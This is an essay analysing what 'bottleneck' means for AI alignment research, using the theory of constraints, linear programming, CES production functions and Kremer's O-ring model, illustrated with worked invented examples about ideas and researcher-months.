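# Can research have a single bottleneck? Ideas and effort as complementary inputs to AI alignment research

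## What it means to say that one input limits research

People who work on AI alignment disagree about what limits particular lines of research. Some say a line of work lacks ideas worth testing, and others say it has far more ideas than people to test them.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, including when a system becomes more capable than its supervisors and they can no longer tell by inspection whether its work is good. Researchers organise this work into agendas, which are lines of research with a shared goal and method. One agenda in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is based on sparse autoencoders. These are shallow networks trained to break another network's internal activity into parts that a person might recognise. Everyone who tries to improve sparse autoencoders or find uses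 for them works on the same agenda.

### Ideas, effort and progress

An idea is a proposal definite enough for someone to test. It may be a method, a hypothesis or a new way of posing the problem, but much of what people call ideas in conversation is too vague to qualify. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong AI model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, which stands in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. In that setting, "Train first on the half of the examples about which the weak teacher is most confident, then on all of them" is an idea because someone can run it and get a result, whereas "Make some use of the weak teacher's confidence" is only a direction. Wen and colleagues write that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to work on them, but a field could have many directions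 and still have few ideas in this sense.

Effort is the work of developing and testing ideas, whether people or AI agents do it. A convenient unit is the researcher-month, one person's full-time work for a month. Compute, the processor time that experiments use, is a separate input, since an agenda can have plenty of people but too few processors. The distinction is less clear with AI agents, because money spent on running them directly buys effort. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 per hour of an agent's research.

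Progress is harder to measure. Only a few alignment problems have a score that measures it directly, and even a good score can mislead. Wen and colleagues used a scale on which 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would after training on the correct answers. One method reached 0.78, but when the team tried it on a production model, the gain on a held-out evaluation was half a point, which is within the noise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and acknowledges that these measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in deployment. Results on these problems may not carry over to open-ended research.

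Whether an input limits research can depend on how research output is measured. More researchers might well increase the number of papers an agenda produces without improving anyone's understanding of how to supervise a smarter system.

### Ten ideas and a stock of researcher-months

In a made-up example, a research agenda has 10 ideas, each idea takes 6 researcher-months to test, and output is the number of ideas tested. With 30 researcher-months, the team can test 5 ideas. An eleventh idea would add nothing because 5 are already waiting, but 6 more researcher-months would allow a sixth test. With 90 researcher-months, the team can test all 10 ideas and have 30 researcher-months left over, so more time would add nothing, but the team could test another idea if it had one. The limiting input changes from effort to ideas at 60 researcher-months, which is just enough to test all 10.

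| Researcher-months | Ideas tested | Gain from one more idea alone | Gain from 6 more months alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

In economics, an input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. At 30 researcher-months, the marginal product of an idea is zero, and that of a researcher-month is a sixth of a test, if part-finished tests count. A binding constraint is a limit the team has fully used up, and relaxing it usually raises output. The middle row is an exception, because the team has exhausted both inputs and more of either one alone adds nothing. The limit on effort binds at 30 months, and the limit on ideas binds at 90. Operations researchers call the gain in the best attainable output from relaxing a constraint by one unit its shadow price. "Bottleneck" is the everyday word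 for a binding constraint, though it has other meanings too in arguments about research.

Ideas and effort are complements in this example, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. An eleventh idea adds nothing for a team with 30 months, but it lets a team with 90 months run one more test. Substitutes are inputs that can replace one another, as an AI agent's hours can replace some of a researcher's. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero in this example because no number of ideas can make up for a missing month.

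In real research, a new idea can help even when the team is short of effort, in at least two ways. First, ideas differ in quality. If the team can tell good ideas from bad before testing them, it can replace the worst of its five chosen ideas with a better eleventh one, improving the agenda despite the backlog. Second, an idea can save effort. A technique that cuts each test from 6 months to 3 lets the team test all ten ideas in the same 30 months.

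### Four readings of "X is the bottleneck"

Read strictly, the claim that X limits research means that adding more of anything other than X gains nothing. Rory Fenton, in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the example of a car plant that makes 100 wheels, 20 front axles and 40 windshields a day. It produces 20 cars, and making 400 wheels the next day would not produce one more. He was describing what happens when a process is as linear as car production, and it is open to question whether research is that linear. The strict claim is easy to refute. If a short-handed team gets a better idea and its results improve at all, effort was not the bottleneck in this sense. Seeing no gain is weaker evidence for the claim, because the addition may have been too small or the wait too short.

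Fenton was replying to a reader who thought that more of any input often raises output, and that the most limiting input just raises it most. This is close to the ranking reading, on which X is the input that gives the largest gain per unit of cost, and other inputs may help as well. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) formalized a similar idea in development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, they asked which reforms a government should attempt first when it cannot attempt them all. They assigned each distortion in an economy a multiplier, λ, equal to the welfare gain from reducing that distortion slightly, leaving aside any effect on the others. A constraint that does not bind has a λ of zero. Several constraints can have a λ above zero, and the "most binding" constraint has the largest.

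Two of their warnings seem to apply to research as well. First, the biggest distortion does not always have the biggest λ. A heavy tax on foreign borrowing, for example, does little harm to growth if firms see nothing worth investing in. Second, relaxing one constraint can make another worse. Cutting a tariff on parts can draw more activity into a protected industry that was already too large, and the country may end up poorer.

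Ranking inputs by cost also requires prices, because ideas and researcher-months have no common unit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that another researcher costs $200,000 a year and adds two useful results, while a $50,000 workshop produces new ideas that add one. The researcher adds more in total, but the workshop adds twice as much per dollar. This agenda's bottleneck is therefore ideas on the ranking reading, although it has no bottleneck on the strict reading.

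Checking a ranking claim requires estimating the marginal product of each input, which is difficult even in a factory. Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, define the bottleneck as the machine whose speed the line's output is most sensitive to. They acknowledge that nobody can measure these sensitivities on a running line or calculate them efficiently, so they infer the bottleneck from how often each machine stands idle because it has nowhere to send its parts or because no parts arrive. The counterpart in research would be ideas waiting for someone to test them, or researchers waiting for something worth testing.

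Such signs can mislead, because a queue can form at a stage that isn't the bottleneck. If 20 ideas arrive each year, testers get through 10, and replicators get through 5, a queue grows in front of the testers, but hiring more testers yields no more replicated results. Price is another sign, since Harvard's Growth Lab expects a binding constraint to be scarce and therefore expensive. That could work for senior researchers, who draw salaries, and for compute. But published ideas are mostly free, so they have no price to check.

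Differences in quality also make it hard to tell whether an input is the constraint. Santos and Hani note in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, and that the massive efforts behind expansions like this one did not, on average, raise incomes. Something other than skills may have been holding those economies back, or the extra years of school may have taught very little, in which case skills could still have been the constraint. Similarly, if a research agenda doubles its headcount and its output doesn't change, either it was never short of effort or the new people didn't bring the kind of effort it needed.

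On the ultimate reading, X is the bottleneck if X will determine whether the agenda eventually succeeds. If all ten ideas are wrong in the example of the team with 10 ideas and 30 researcher-months, six more researcher-months would still produce one more completed test, so effort is the bottleneck on the strict reading. But more effort on those ten ideas cannot make the agenda succeed, because success depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Measurements of what helps today therefore provide little evidence about the ultimate bottleneck. Better evidence would be a comparison of finished agendas, to see what the successes had and the failures lacked, or an argument that the known methods cannot reach the goal however well people carry them out. Alignment is a young field and has few finished agendas to compare.

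On the unbuyable reading, X is the bottleneck because no amount of money can buy it in the time available. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, comes close to this. It separates causes where extra money buys substantial progress from causes where the main difficulty is finding people with a specific skill. It calls the latter "talent constrained" and adds that many causes are short of both. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, similarly heard in 23 interviews in late 2025 that even where funding exists, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops.

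The obvious way to test whether money can buy the missing talent is to offer higher pay. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *talent vs funding constraints* cites Vipul Naik's 2014 suggestion that organisations complaining of a talent shortage might not be paying enough. If higher pay fills the post, the team could buy the talent it lacked. But the recruit may have left another alignment agenda, in which case the higher pay has not added talent to the field as a whole.

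It is less clear what raising the offer would mean for ideas. It could mean paying people to search for them and counting the testable proposals that result. *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* argues that ideas often only seem scarce, that people cling to their first big idea because it is the only one they have had, and that the remedy is to go and find others. The essay's two main examples from its author's own life are an algorithm for factoring integers and another for managing investments, neither of which worked out. These examples are decent evidence that people who look for new ideas find them, but much weaker evidence that they find good ones.

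### Disagreement in words

Suppose Priya and Tom are both looking at the agenda with 10 ideas and 30 researcher-months. Priya says effort is the bottleneck, because five ideas are already waiting and an eleventh would have to wait too. Tom says ideas are the bottleneck, because he expects all ten to fail. They could agree on every fact, including Tom's forecast, and both be right, because Priya is making the strict claim and Tom is making the ultimate one. Neither person's reason counts against the other's claim. They disagree only if Priya thinks one of the ten ideas will work.

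A few years after 80,000 Hours began promoting the term "talent gap", it reported that people were increasingly confused about what the term meant, and it accepted part of the blame.

The same care helps with claims that name neither ideas nor effort. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper on using AI to automate alignment research, argues that the principal bottleneck is structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. Because "principal" only ranks the limits, a reader could agree that institutions matter most and still expect more capable AI systems to speed up the research, which the strict reading would rule out. Wen and colleagues group ideas with effort, and expect the bottleneck to shift from both proposing ideas and carrying them out to designing the evaluations that score the results.

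People can also agree on what the bottleneck is but disagree about what to do. Suppose two funders both say that senior researchers are the bottleneck for an agenda. One means that hiring another would bring more progress per dollar than anything else, and wants to raise salaries. The other means that no salary would secure another within two years, and wants to spend the money on compute.

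## What the theory of constraints claims, and when two constraints bind at once

The most developed argument for finding a bottleneck and concentrating on it comes from factory management. In the late 1970s Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist, wrote a scheduling program for a neighbour whose plant made chicken coops, and the plant's output soon tripled. *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007) traces how the program became a commercial product and then a general approach called the theory of constraints. Goldratt set out the theory's core ideas in *The Goal* (1984), a novel he wrote with Jeff Cox about a manager who has three months to turn his plant around.

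### Throughput and the five focusing steps

Goldratt judged a factory by its throughput, the rate at which it makes money through sales, so parts in a warehouse add nothing. Most American plants at the time judged workers by how busy they were, and some workers ignored Goldratt's schedules and made unneeded parts to avoid looking idle. A research team makes the same mistake if it wants tested results but judges itself by how many proposals it writes.

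In this theory, a constraint is anything that keeps a system from doing better at its goal, such as a slow machine, a shortage of customers or a company rule. Goldratt held that every system has at least one constraint and at most a few. The usual argument for "at least one" is that a system without any constraint would have unlimited output. That argument is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that constraints are few. The claim that they are few is most plausible for a production line, where everything passes through every machine and the slowest machine limits the output of the whole line.

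Goldratt gave managers five steps for dealing with a constraint. Here is how they might apply to the made-up agenda from the previous section, which has 10 ideas, 30 researcher-months and tests that take 6 months each.

1. Identify the constraint. Five ideas are waiting for someone to test them, so it is effort.
2. Exploit the constraint, which means getting as much as possible out of it before buying more. The team takes paperwork away from its testers and drops any test whose result would change nobody's mind.
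3. Subordinate everything else to the constraint. The rest of the system works at the pace the constraint can handle, even if some people are idle at times. The team cancels its brainstorming workshops, since more ideas would only lengthen the queue.
4. Elevate the constraint by adding capacity. The team hires until it has 90 researcher-months.
5. If the constraint no longer binds, go back to the first step, and don't let inertia set in. The team can now test all ten ideas with months to spare, so it is short of ideas and should bring back the workshops.

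The fifth step matters a lot for arguments about research because it shows that Goldratt expected the constraint to move. He claimed that a system has one main constraint (or a few) at a time, not that the constraint stays the same. Someone who follows him and calls effort the bottleneck of an agenda is describing the present, and should expect a different bottleneck after enough hiring.

For day-to-day scheduling, Goldratt proposed a method called drum-buffer-rope. The drum is the constraint, which sets the pace for the whole plant. The buffer is a stock of work that waits in front of the drum, so that the drum can keep working during a breakdown upstream. The rope is a rule that the plant releases new material only as fast as the drum uses it. If the buffer is five days long, the plant releases each order five days before the drum is due to start on it. The other machines need spare capacity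 to refill the buffer after a breakdown. A research team with too few testers could similarly keep a short queue of well-specified ideas and add to it only when a tester takes one.

The evidence that the theory works in factories is fairly good, but more mixed than its supporters suggest. Watson and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, cite tests in which plants that used it produced more with less stock than plants that used rival methods. But they also list conflicting comparisons with just-in-time production, in which each stage makes parts only as the next stage needs them. Goldratt's method did better in some, just-in-time did better in one, and in another the result depended on how much stock the plant held. Watson and colleagues blame the conflict on loose definitions of what applying the theory involves.

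### Two scarce inputs in a linear programme

Linear programming, an older method from operations research, makes no assumption about how many constraints bind. The planner writes down what each activity uses and what it is worth, then calculates the best plan. The solution shows how many constraints bind.

Suppose an agenda can run two types of project (the figures are again invented). Type x needs 2 idea-units and 1 effort-unit, and might be a quick experiment that combines two new ideas. Type y needs 1 idea-unit and 2 effort-units, and might be a thorough test of a single idea. Each project is worth 1, part-finished projects count in proportion, and the team has 12 units of each input. It wants to make x + y as large as possible, subject to:

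- 2x + y ≤ 12 (ideas)
- x + 2y ≤ 12 (effort)

The best plan is x = y = 4, for an output of 8. Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 24, so x + y can't exceed 8. The plan uses all 12 idea-units and all 12 effort-units, so both constraints bind.

If the team gets one more idea-unit and no more effort, it can run 2/3 of a project more of type x and 1/3 of a project less of type y. This uses exactly the extra idea-unit, leaves total effort unchanged, and raises output by 1/3. The shadow price of an idea-unit is therefore 1/3, and by symmetry so is that of an effort-unit. So this agenda has no bottleneck on the strict reading, and on the ranking reading its bottleneck is whichever unit is cheaper to buy.

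Shadow prices obey a rule called complementary slackness. At the best plan, an input with some left over has a shadow price of zero, so an input with a positive shadow price has none left over. Likewise, if the team runs a type of project, the inputs it needs, valued at their shadow prices, add up to exactly what the project is worth. For type x, 2 × 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. An input can also have a shadow price of zero when none is left over, as in the earlier team's case at exactly 60 researcher-months.

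The next table keeps effort at 12 units and varies the supply of ideas.

| Idea-units | Best plan | Output | Shadow price of an idea-unit | Shadow price of an effort-unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x = 0, y = 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | x = 4, y = 4 | 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 18 | x = 8, y = 2 | 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | x = 12, y = 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

Below 6 idea-units, only ideas bind. The team runs nothing but type y, which gets the most out of each idea, and has effort to spare. Between 6 and 24 both inputs bind, and above 24 only effort does. These limits come from the projects themselves. Type y uses half an idea-unit for each unit of effort and type x uses two, so whenever the team's own ratio lies between a half and two, it can use up both inputs by mixing the types. The agenda with 10 ideas had only one kind of test, which shrinks this range to a single point. (With many kinds of project, the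 switching between inputs becomes smooth, which is how economists usually model it.)

This also complicates Goldratt's fifth step. Suppose the team starts with 4 idea-units and acquires 8 more. The first two each add 1 to output, and the other six each add 1/3. Ideas and effort now both bind, so a limit on effort alone has not replaced the limit on ideas.

Leaving aside ties and caps on particular projects, the best plan mixes two types of project only if at least two inputs bind. So an agenda that deliberately includes some projects that need many ideas and others that need a lot of labour may be short of both ideas and effort. This is weak evidence, because a team might also mix projects to spread its risks or train new people.

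### The dispute over the product-mix rule

Goldratt's followers have a rule for deciding what to make when a factory can't meet all its orders. The manager finds the constraint, divides each product's profit after material costs by the minutes it needs at the constraint, and makes the products with the highest ratios first.

The rule fails in the example with 12 units of each input. If the team decides that ideas are the constraint, type y looks twice as good as type x, because it yields 1 per idea-unit instead of 1/2. The team then runs only type y, and effort runs out after six projects. Half the ideas go unused, and output is 6 when it could have been 8. If the team decides that effort is the constraint, it runs only type x and again gets 6, a quarter less than it could have produced.

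Plenert (1993), in *Optimizing theory of constraints when multiple constrained resources exist*, made this criticism of the rule and argued for linear programming with whole units instead. Hsu and Chung (1998), in *The TOC-based algorithm for solving product mix problems*, adapted one of his examples. A factory makes four products, R, S, T and U, on seven machines, each with 2,400 minutes available. Meeting all the demand would overload five of the machines. Machine B would be the most overloaded, by 1,050 minutes, so a manager following the rule treats B as the constraint. U earns the least per minute on B, so the manager cuts it from 150 units to 80. That brings B down to exactly 2,400 minutes, but the factory still can't carry out the plan, because it needs 2,900 minutes on machine A and 2,950 on machine D.

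The best feasible plan earns about $11,873 and uses machines A, B and D at full capacity. Its shadow prices are about $3.87 for a minute on A and $0.53 for a minute on B or D. (Hsu and Chung print the price for A as 58/13, which looks like a misprint for 58/15.) An extra minute on A is therefore worth about seven times as much as one on the most overloaded machine.

Hsu and Chung thought the rule could be repaired. Their version repeats the first two focusing steps before anyone acts on the plan. The manager finds the machine that the current plan overloads most, recalculates what each product earns there, adjusts the plan and looks again. In their example, this reaches the best plan in three rounds. The plan after each round matches a step of the dual simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programmes. Fredendall and Lea (1997), in *Improving the product mix heuristic in the theory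 of constraints*, also revised the rule to cover cases where the original missed the best plan. Cheng and Balakrishnan (2000) concluded that a manager does better using linear programming.

Ranking options by value per unit of the constraint can also fail when there is only one constraint. Linhares (2009), in *Theory of constraints and the combinatorial complexity of the product-mix decision*, showed that when a factory must make whole units, the best plan can include the product with the lowest ratio. Suppose a team has 10 researcher-months. It could run one project that takes 6 months and is worth 9, or two that take 5 months each and are worth 7 each. The 6-month project has the better ratio, but it leaves 4 months unused and yields 9, whereas the two shorter projects yield 14. Research projects are large and hard to divide, so this will happen often.

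Goldratt's defenders reply that the critics are applying the wrong test. According to Watson and colleagues, many defenders think optimised schedules are elegant but fail as soon as real-world variability breaks their assumptions. *When less is better* argues that the theory aims for plans that are good enough in an unpredictable setting and shouldn't compete with methods that seek the best plan.

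I think this is a good answer to the complaint that the rule isn't optimal, particularly for research, where nobody knows the inputs to a linear programme precisely. But it doesn't deal well with the seven-machine factory, where the rule's plan was impossible even without variability.

### Bottlenecks that move

Variability also complicates the idea of a bottleneck. Suppose two stations work in sequence, and each can process either 1 or 3 units per period, with equal probability and independently of the other, so each averages 2. With no buffer between them, each period's output is the smaller of the two numbers. Three of the four equally likely combinations contain a 1, so average output is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5.

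The two stations are equally fast on average, so the missing half-unit can't be attributed to either one alone. In some periods the first station holds up the line, in some the second does, and in others they run at the same speed. If either station could process 3 units every time, average output would rise to 2. If both could, it would rise to 3. Averaged over time, both stations limit output, and improving one raises output more after the other has been improved.

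A buffer recovers some of the loss, because the first station's good periods can then make up for its bad ones. Room for 2 units between the stations raises the average to 1.75, room for 18 raises it to 1.95, and room for 98 raises it to 1.99. The first few places are useful and easy to provide, but removing the last of the loss takes a very large stock.

Trietsch (2004), in *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, based a critique of Goldratt on this kind of variability. He accepts that the method often succeeds in practice, but finds an inconsistency in it. Drum-buffer-rope needs one clear constraint and spare capacity everywhere else, which is why Goldratt opposed balancing a plant's capacities. But each time a manager carries out the fourth step, the constraint's capacity rises closer to that of the other machines. After enough repetitions,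 the plant is balanced and the bottleneck shifts from machine to machine.

Trietsch would ask how often each resource is the bottleneck, which he calls its criticality, rather than which resource is the bottleneck. His rule of thumb is that a resource's criticality should roughly equal its share of the cost of the whole system. Say a system is worth $2.5 million and one part accounts for $1 million, or 40%. Spending $10,000 expands that part by 1%. If the part is always the bottleneck, the system's output also rises by 1%, which is worth $25,000. If it is the bottleneck only 40% of the time, the gain is worth $10,000 and the investment just breaks even. Expensive resources should therefore be the bottleneck more often than cheap ones, and no resource should be the bottleneck all the time.

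If that carries over to research, the right balance depends on the resources needed to produce ideas and to test them. When ideas take few resources to produce and many to test, an agenda's managers should keep enough ideas in stock that testers seldom run out. Effort will then usually look like the bottleneck, but this would be a sign of good management, not evidence that they should hire more people.

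Trietsch also pointed out that the rope limits the work waiting before the drum but not the work after it, so if a later stage slows down, unfinished work piles up there. His remedy is to cap unfinished work across the whole system, which doesn't require knowing where the bottleneck is. A research group could likewise cap the number of ideas in progress, including those awaiting replication or writing up.

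### How far research resembles a factory

Goldratt extended his theory from factories to projects in *Critical Chain* (1997), the closest he came to research. He told planners to give each task a time estimate it had a 50% chance of meeting, and to pool the safety margins they had been adding to individual tasks into one buffer at the end of the project. Critics objected that the usual size of this buffer had little justification. Factory managers can adjust their buffers as they learn how variable their machines are, but Watson and colleagues acknowledge that a project usually happens once and makes something unique. A project manager therefore has less chance to learn, especially in research.

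Research also has no fixed route. On a production line, a planner knows which machines each part will use and for how long, so they can add up the load on each machine. An alignment experiment might need a new dataset, then a new training run, then a return to the theory, and nobody can list these steps in advance. The closest manufacturing equivalent is a job shop, where each order takes its own path through the machines. *Complexity and workload considerations in product mix decisions* used simulations to compare planning methods, and found that the theory's existing ways of identifying the bottleneck are inaccurate for complex job shops. They are unlikely to be more accurate for research.

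Rework, at least, fits the theory quite well. One of the two bottlenecks in *The Goal* is the heat-treatment furnace, and some parts go through it several times. Repeated work at the constraint uses up the capacity that limits total output. Suppose that a third of the tests on the agenda with 10 ideas fail for technical reasons, and that the team has to rerun them, with the same risk of failure each time. An idea then takes 9 researcher-months on average instead of 6. A team with 90 researcher-months had 30 to spare and was short of ideas, but now it needs all 90. Someone who counted researchers and ideas but didn't know the failure rate would get the bottleneck wrong.

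Adding capacity also takes longer in research than in a factory. Pinto objects in *Some constraints on the theory of constraints* that people often start late on projects because they are still learning the work, and that tighter scheduling doesn't fix this. Senior colleagues do much of the teaching, so hiring can reduce the effort available for testing before it increases it.

Uncertain quality is a more serious problem, because the calculation depends on what each project is worth. A factory knows the price of its products, but a research team is uncertain about the value of its projects. If the team with 12 idea-units and 12 effort-units has type x projects worth 3 each and type y projects still worth 1, its best plan is six projects of type x and none of type y. This uses all the ideas but only half the effort, so only ideas bind. If type x is instead worth less than half as much as type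 y, the best plan is six projects of type y, and only effort binds. Two people could therefore agree on how many ideas and researchers an agenda has, and on what every project needs, but disagree about the bottleneck because they disagree about which projects are promising.

Finally, untested ideas lose value in a buffer faster than metal parts do. Another group may test an idea first, or a new generation of models may make it irrelevant. Suppose a team tests one idea a month in order of arrival, and each waiting idea has a 5% chance of going stale each month. An idea that joins a queue of 3 waits three months and has about a 14% chance of being stale when the team reaches it. In a queue of 12, it waits a year, and the chance rises to about 46%. The team could test the newest ideas first, but then the oldest would stay in the queue until they were worthless. So a team with a long list of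 untested ideas can still be short of usable ones.

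## How production functions describe complementary inputs

In the linear programme, the value of an extra idea fell in sudden steps because the team could run only two types of project. A real team has many ways to trade ideas against effort. It can test an idea quickly or thoroughly, and it can sometimes make up for a mediocre idea with a lot of careful work. Economists describe gradual trade-offs like these with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs.

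### The constant-elasticity function

A common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. With I for ideas and L for effort, it is

Y = A[aI^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, A is the team's overall productivity, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on ideas. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If effort becomes 1% more expensive relative to ideas, a team that wants the same output as cheaply as possible will raise its ratio of ideas to effort by about σ%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses this relationship to estimate σ for AI companies, with research compute and staff as the two inputs.

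The function has three well-known special cases.

- When σ = 0, Y = A × min(I, L). Economists call this fixed proportions. The agenda with 10 ideas works this way if six researcher-months count as one unit of effort.
- When σ = 1, Y = A × I^a × L^(1−a). This is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which 1% more ideas always raises output by about a%, however many ideas the team already has.
- When σ is infinite, Y = A[aI + (1−a)L]. The inputs are perfect substitutes, and a team with no ideas at all still produces something.

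In the intermediate case where σ = 0.5, a = 0.5 and A = 1, the formula reduces to Y = 2IL/(I + L), which is easy to calculate by hand. A team with one unit of each input has an output of 1. The next table keeps a = 0.5 and A = 1 and shows how that team's output changes when it gets more effort but no more ideas.

| σ | Output with 10 units of effort | With 100 units | With unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
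| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, the supply of ideas puts a ceiling on output, but how much the ceiling matters depends heavily on how far below 1 σ is. At 0.5, ten times the effort brings output most of the way to the ceiling. At 0.9, a hundred times the effort brings output to less than 2% of the ceiling, and for most purposes the production function might as well be Cobb-Douglas. Ten times the effort would then multiply output by 2.94, compared with 3.16 under Cobb-Douglas, and an observer would have trouble detecting the difference.

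The word "complements" has two senses. In the sense used so far, each input is worth more when there is more of the other. This holds in every row of the table with a finite σ above zero (and at exactly zero, but in jumps). Even at σ = 2, ten times the effort roughly doubles the marginal product of an idea. But many economists, including Whitfill and Wu, reserve "gross complements" for inputs with σ below 1. A fixed supply of one input puts a ceiling on output only when the inputs are gross complements. So ideas and effort could be complements in the first sense without a shortage of either ever stopping progress.

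### How one input can limit output while the other still helps

The team with σ = 0.5, one unit of ideas and ten units of effort has an output of 1.82, which can't exceed 2 without more ideas. One more unit of effort would add about 0.015, while one more unit of ideas would add about 1.5.

The marginal products of the two inputs are:

- ideas: 2L²/(I + L)²
- effort: 2I²/(I + L)²

Neither can be zero as long as the team has some of both inputs. But dividing the first by the second gives (L/I)², so the gap widens with the square of the imbalance. A team with ten times as much effort as ideas gets 100 times as much from a little more of the scarce input as from a little more of the plentiful one. (With a Cobb-Douglas function and equal weights, it would get 10 times as much.)

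On the strict reading, this team has no bottleneck, and no other mix of inputs would give it one. But if the team's leader said "ideas are the bottleneck", the claim would be close enough to true that nobody would be badly misled by acting on it.

Percentages describe the situation better. For this team, 1% more ideas raises output by about 0.91%, and 1% more effort raises it by about 0.09%. The two figures add up to 1% because 1% more of both inputs produces 1% more output. With three times as much effort as ideas, the figures would be 0.75% and 0.25%, and with equal amounts they would be 0.5% each. They change gradually with the ratio of effort to ideas, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer on whether ideas are the constraint has to choose a cut-off.

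### What happens when a team can buy both inputs

Now suppose that a unit of ideas and a unit of effort each cost $1, and that the team has $20 to spend. Its best choice is 10 units of each. Output is then 10, and both marginal products are 0.5, so the team would gain nothing by moving a dollar from one input to the other.

If the team has only 2 units of ideas and puts the rest into 18 units of effort, its output is 3.6. The marginal product of ideas is 1.62 and that of effort is 0.02. Exchanging one unit of effort for one of ideas would raise output to 5.1, so the team should do so if it can.

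A gap this large therefore needs an explanation. The team may be misallocating its money, perhaps because its grants pay for salaries but not for workshops or time to read. Or it may be unable to buy more ideas at the listed price, or at any price. These explanations call for different remedies, but the marginal products are the same under both, so we can't use them to determine which explanation is right.

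If the inputs have different prices, the team should compare marginal products per dollar. Suppose a unit of ideas costs $81 and a unit of effort still costs $1. Two units of ideas and 18 of effort then cost $180, and no other way of spending $180 produces more, because an extra unit of ideas adds 81 times as much output as an extra unit of effort but also costs 81 times as much. A large gap in marginal products therefore indicates a poor mix of inputs only if the gap in prices is smaller.

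On the ranking reading, the bottleneck is the input with the largest gain per unit of cost. If a team buys both inputs freely and spends its money well, the gains per dollar are equal and there is no bottleneck, however strongly ideas and effort depend on each other. A ranking claim makes sense only if something has stopped the team from reaching its best mix, such as a funder's rules, a slow hiring process or a shortage of one input.

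In the $180 example, the team spends 90% of its money on ideas, and 1% more ideas would raise its output by 0.9%. These figures match because when a team has chosen the cheapest mix of inputs for its output, each input's share of the cost equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. Trietsch's closely related rule for balancing a factory sets how often a resource is the bottleneck according to its share of the cost.

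High returns to a missing input don't guarantee that anyone will supply it. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, points out that markets may fail to remove bottlenecks in public goods such as police protection, electricity and roads. Published research ideas are public goods too, since their authors can't charge the people who use them. Some firms make an input themselves when suppliers aren't good enough. McDonald's set up its own beef production in Russia because it could neither buy good enough beef there nor import it. A research group that can't buy ideas could similarly give its staff time to look for them, but Kremer warns that a firm that does more for itself has more tasks that can go wrong.

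### Kremer's O-ring function

Kremer was mainly interested in products that a single mistake can ruin. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold.

He imagined a product that takes n tasks, and gave each task a quality q between 0 and 1. This is the share of the product's maximum value that it keeps, on average, after someone has done that task. A q of 0.95 might mean that the worker ruins the product one time in twenty, or that the worker always takes 5% off its value. Leaving out machinery, expected output is

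y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is output per worker if everyone does their task perfectly.

Suppose a research project has ten stages, from choosing the question to writing up the result, and each has a quality of 0.9. If the qualities multiply, the project keeps 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its maximum value. Perfecting any one stage raises this to 39%, a relative gain of 11%. Perfecting two gives a gain of 23%, and perfecting all ten nearly triples the project's value. The stages are complements because each is worth more when the others go well. But the project has no single bottleneck, because the same improvement to any stage would add the same value.

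If one stage has a quality of 0.3 and the other nine stay at 0.9, the project keeps only 12% of its value. Perfecting the weak stage more than triples output. Perfecting any other stage still adds 11%, because the percentage gain depends only on the quality of the stage that improves. A very weak stage therefore makes improvements elsewhere less valuable, since the 11% applies to a much smaller output, but it doesn't make them useless.

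Weakness in some tasks can do lasting damage by discouraging people from getting better at the others. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of two tasks across a whole economy cuts output by 75%. The reward for being good at any other task also falls by 75%, so people invest less in those skills and output falls further. Similarly, if a research field is bad at telling which results are correct, its members may have less reason to become good at finding ideas.

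The O-ring function has the Cobb-Douglas form, with an exponent of 1 on each q, so the qualities aren't gross complements by the standard of the last table. A low q puts a ceiling on output only because the other qs can't exceed 1. A team can't make up for a stage at 0.3 by doing another stage at 3. This probably describes most research better than a low σ does, because there is a limit to how well anyone can run an experiment.

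Kremer also assumed that quantity can't substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar objection to standard growth models. If a model simply adds up researchers, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

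There are exceptions. Kremer notes that a second pilot can take over if the first makes a mistake, so two people on the same task partly replace each other. If two testers each get the right answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 91% of the time, but that helps only if someone can tell which one. Many weak attempts may well replace one good one where a computer can score the results, but they probably won't where judging a result takes as much skill as producing it.

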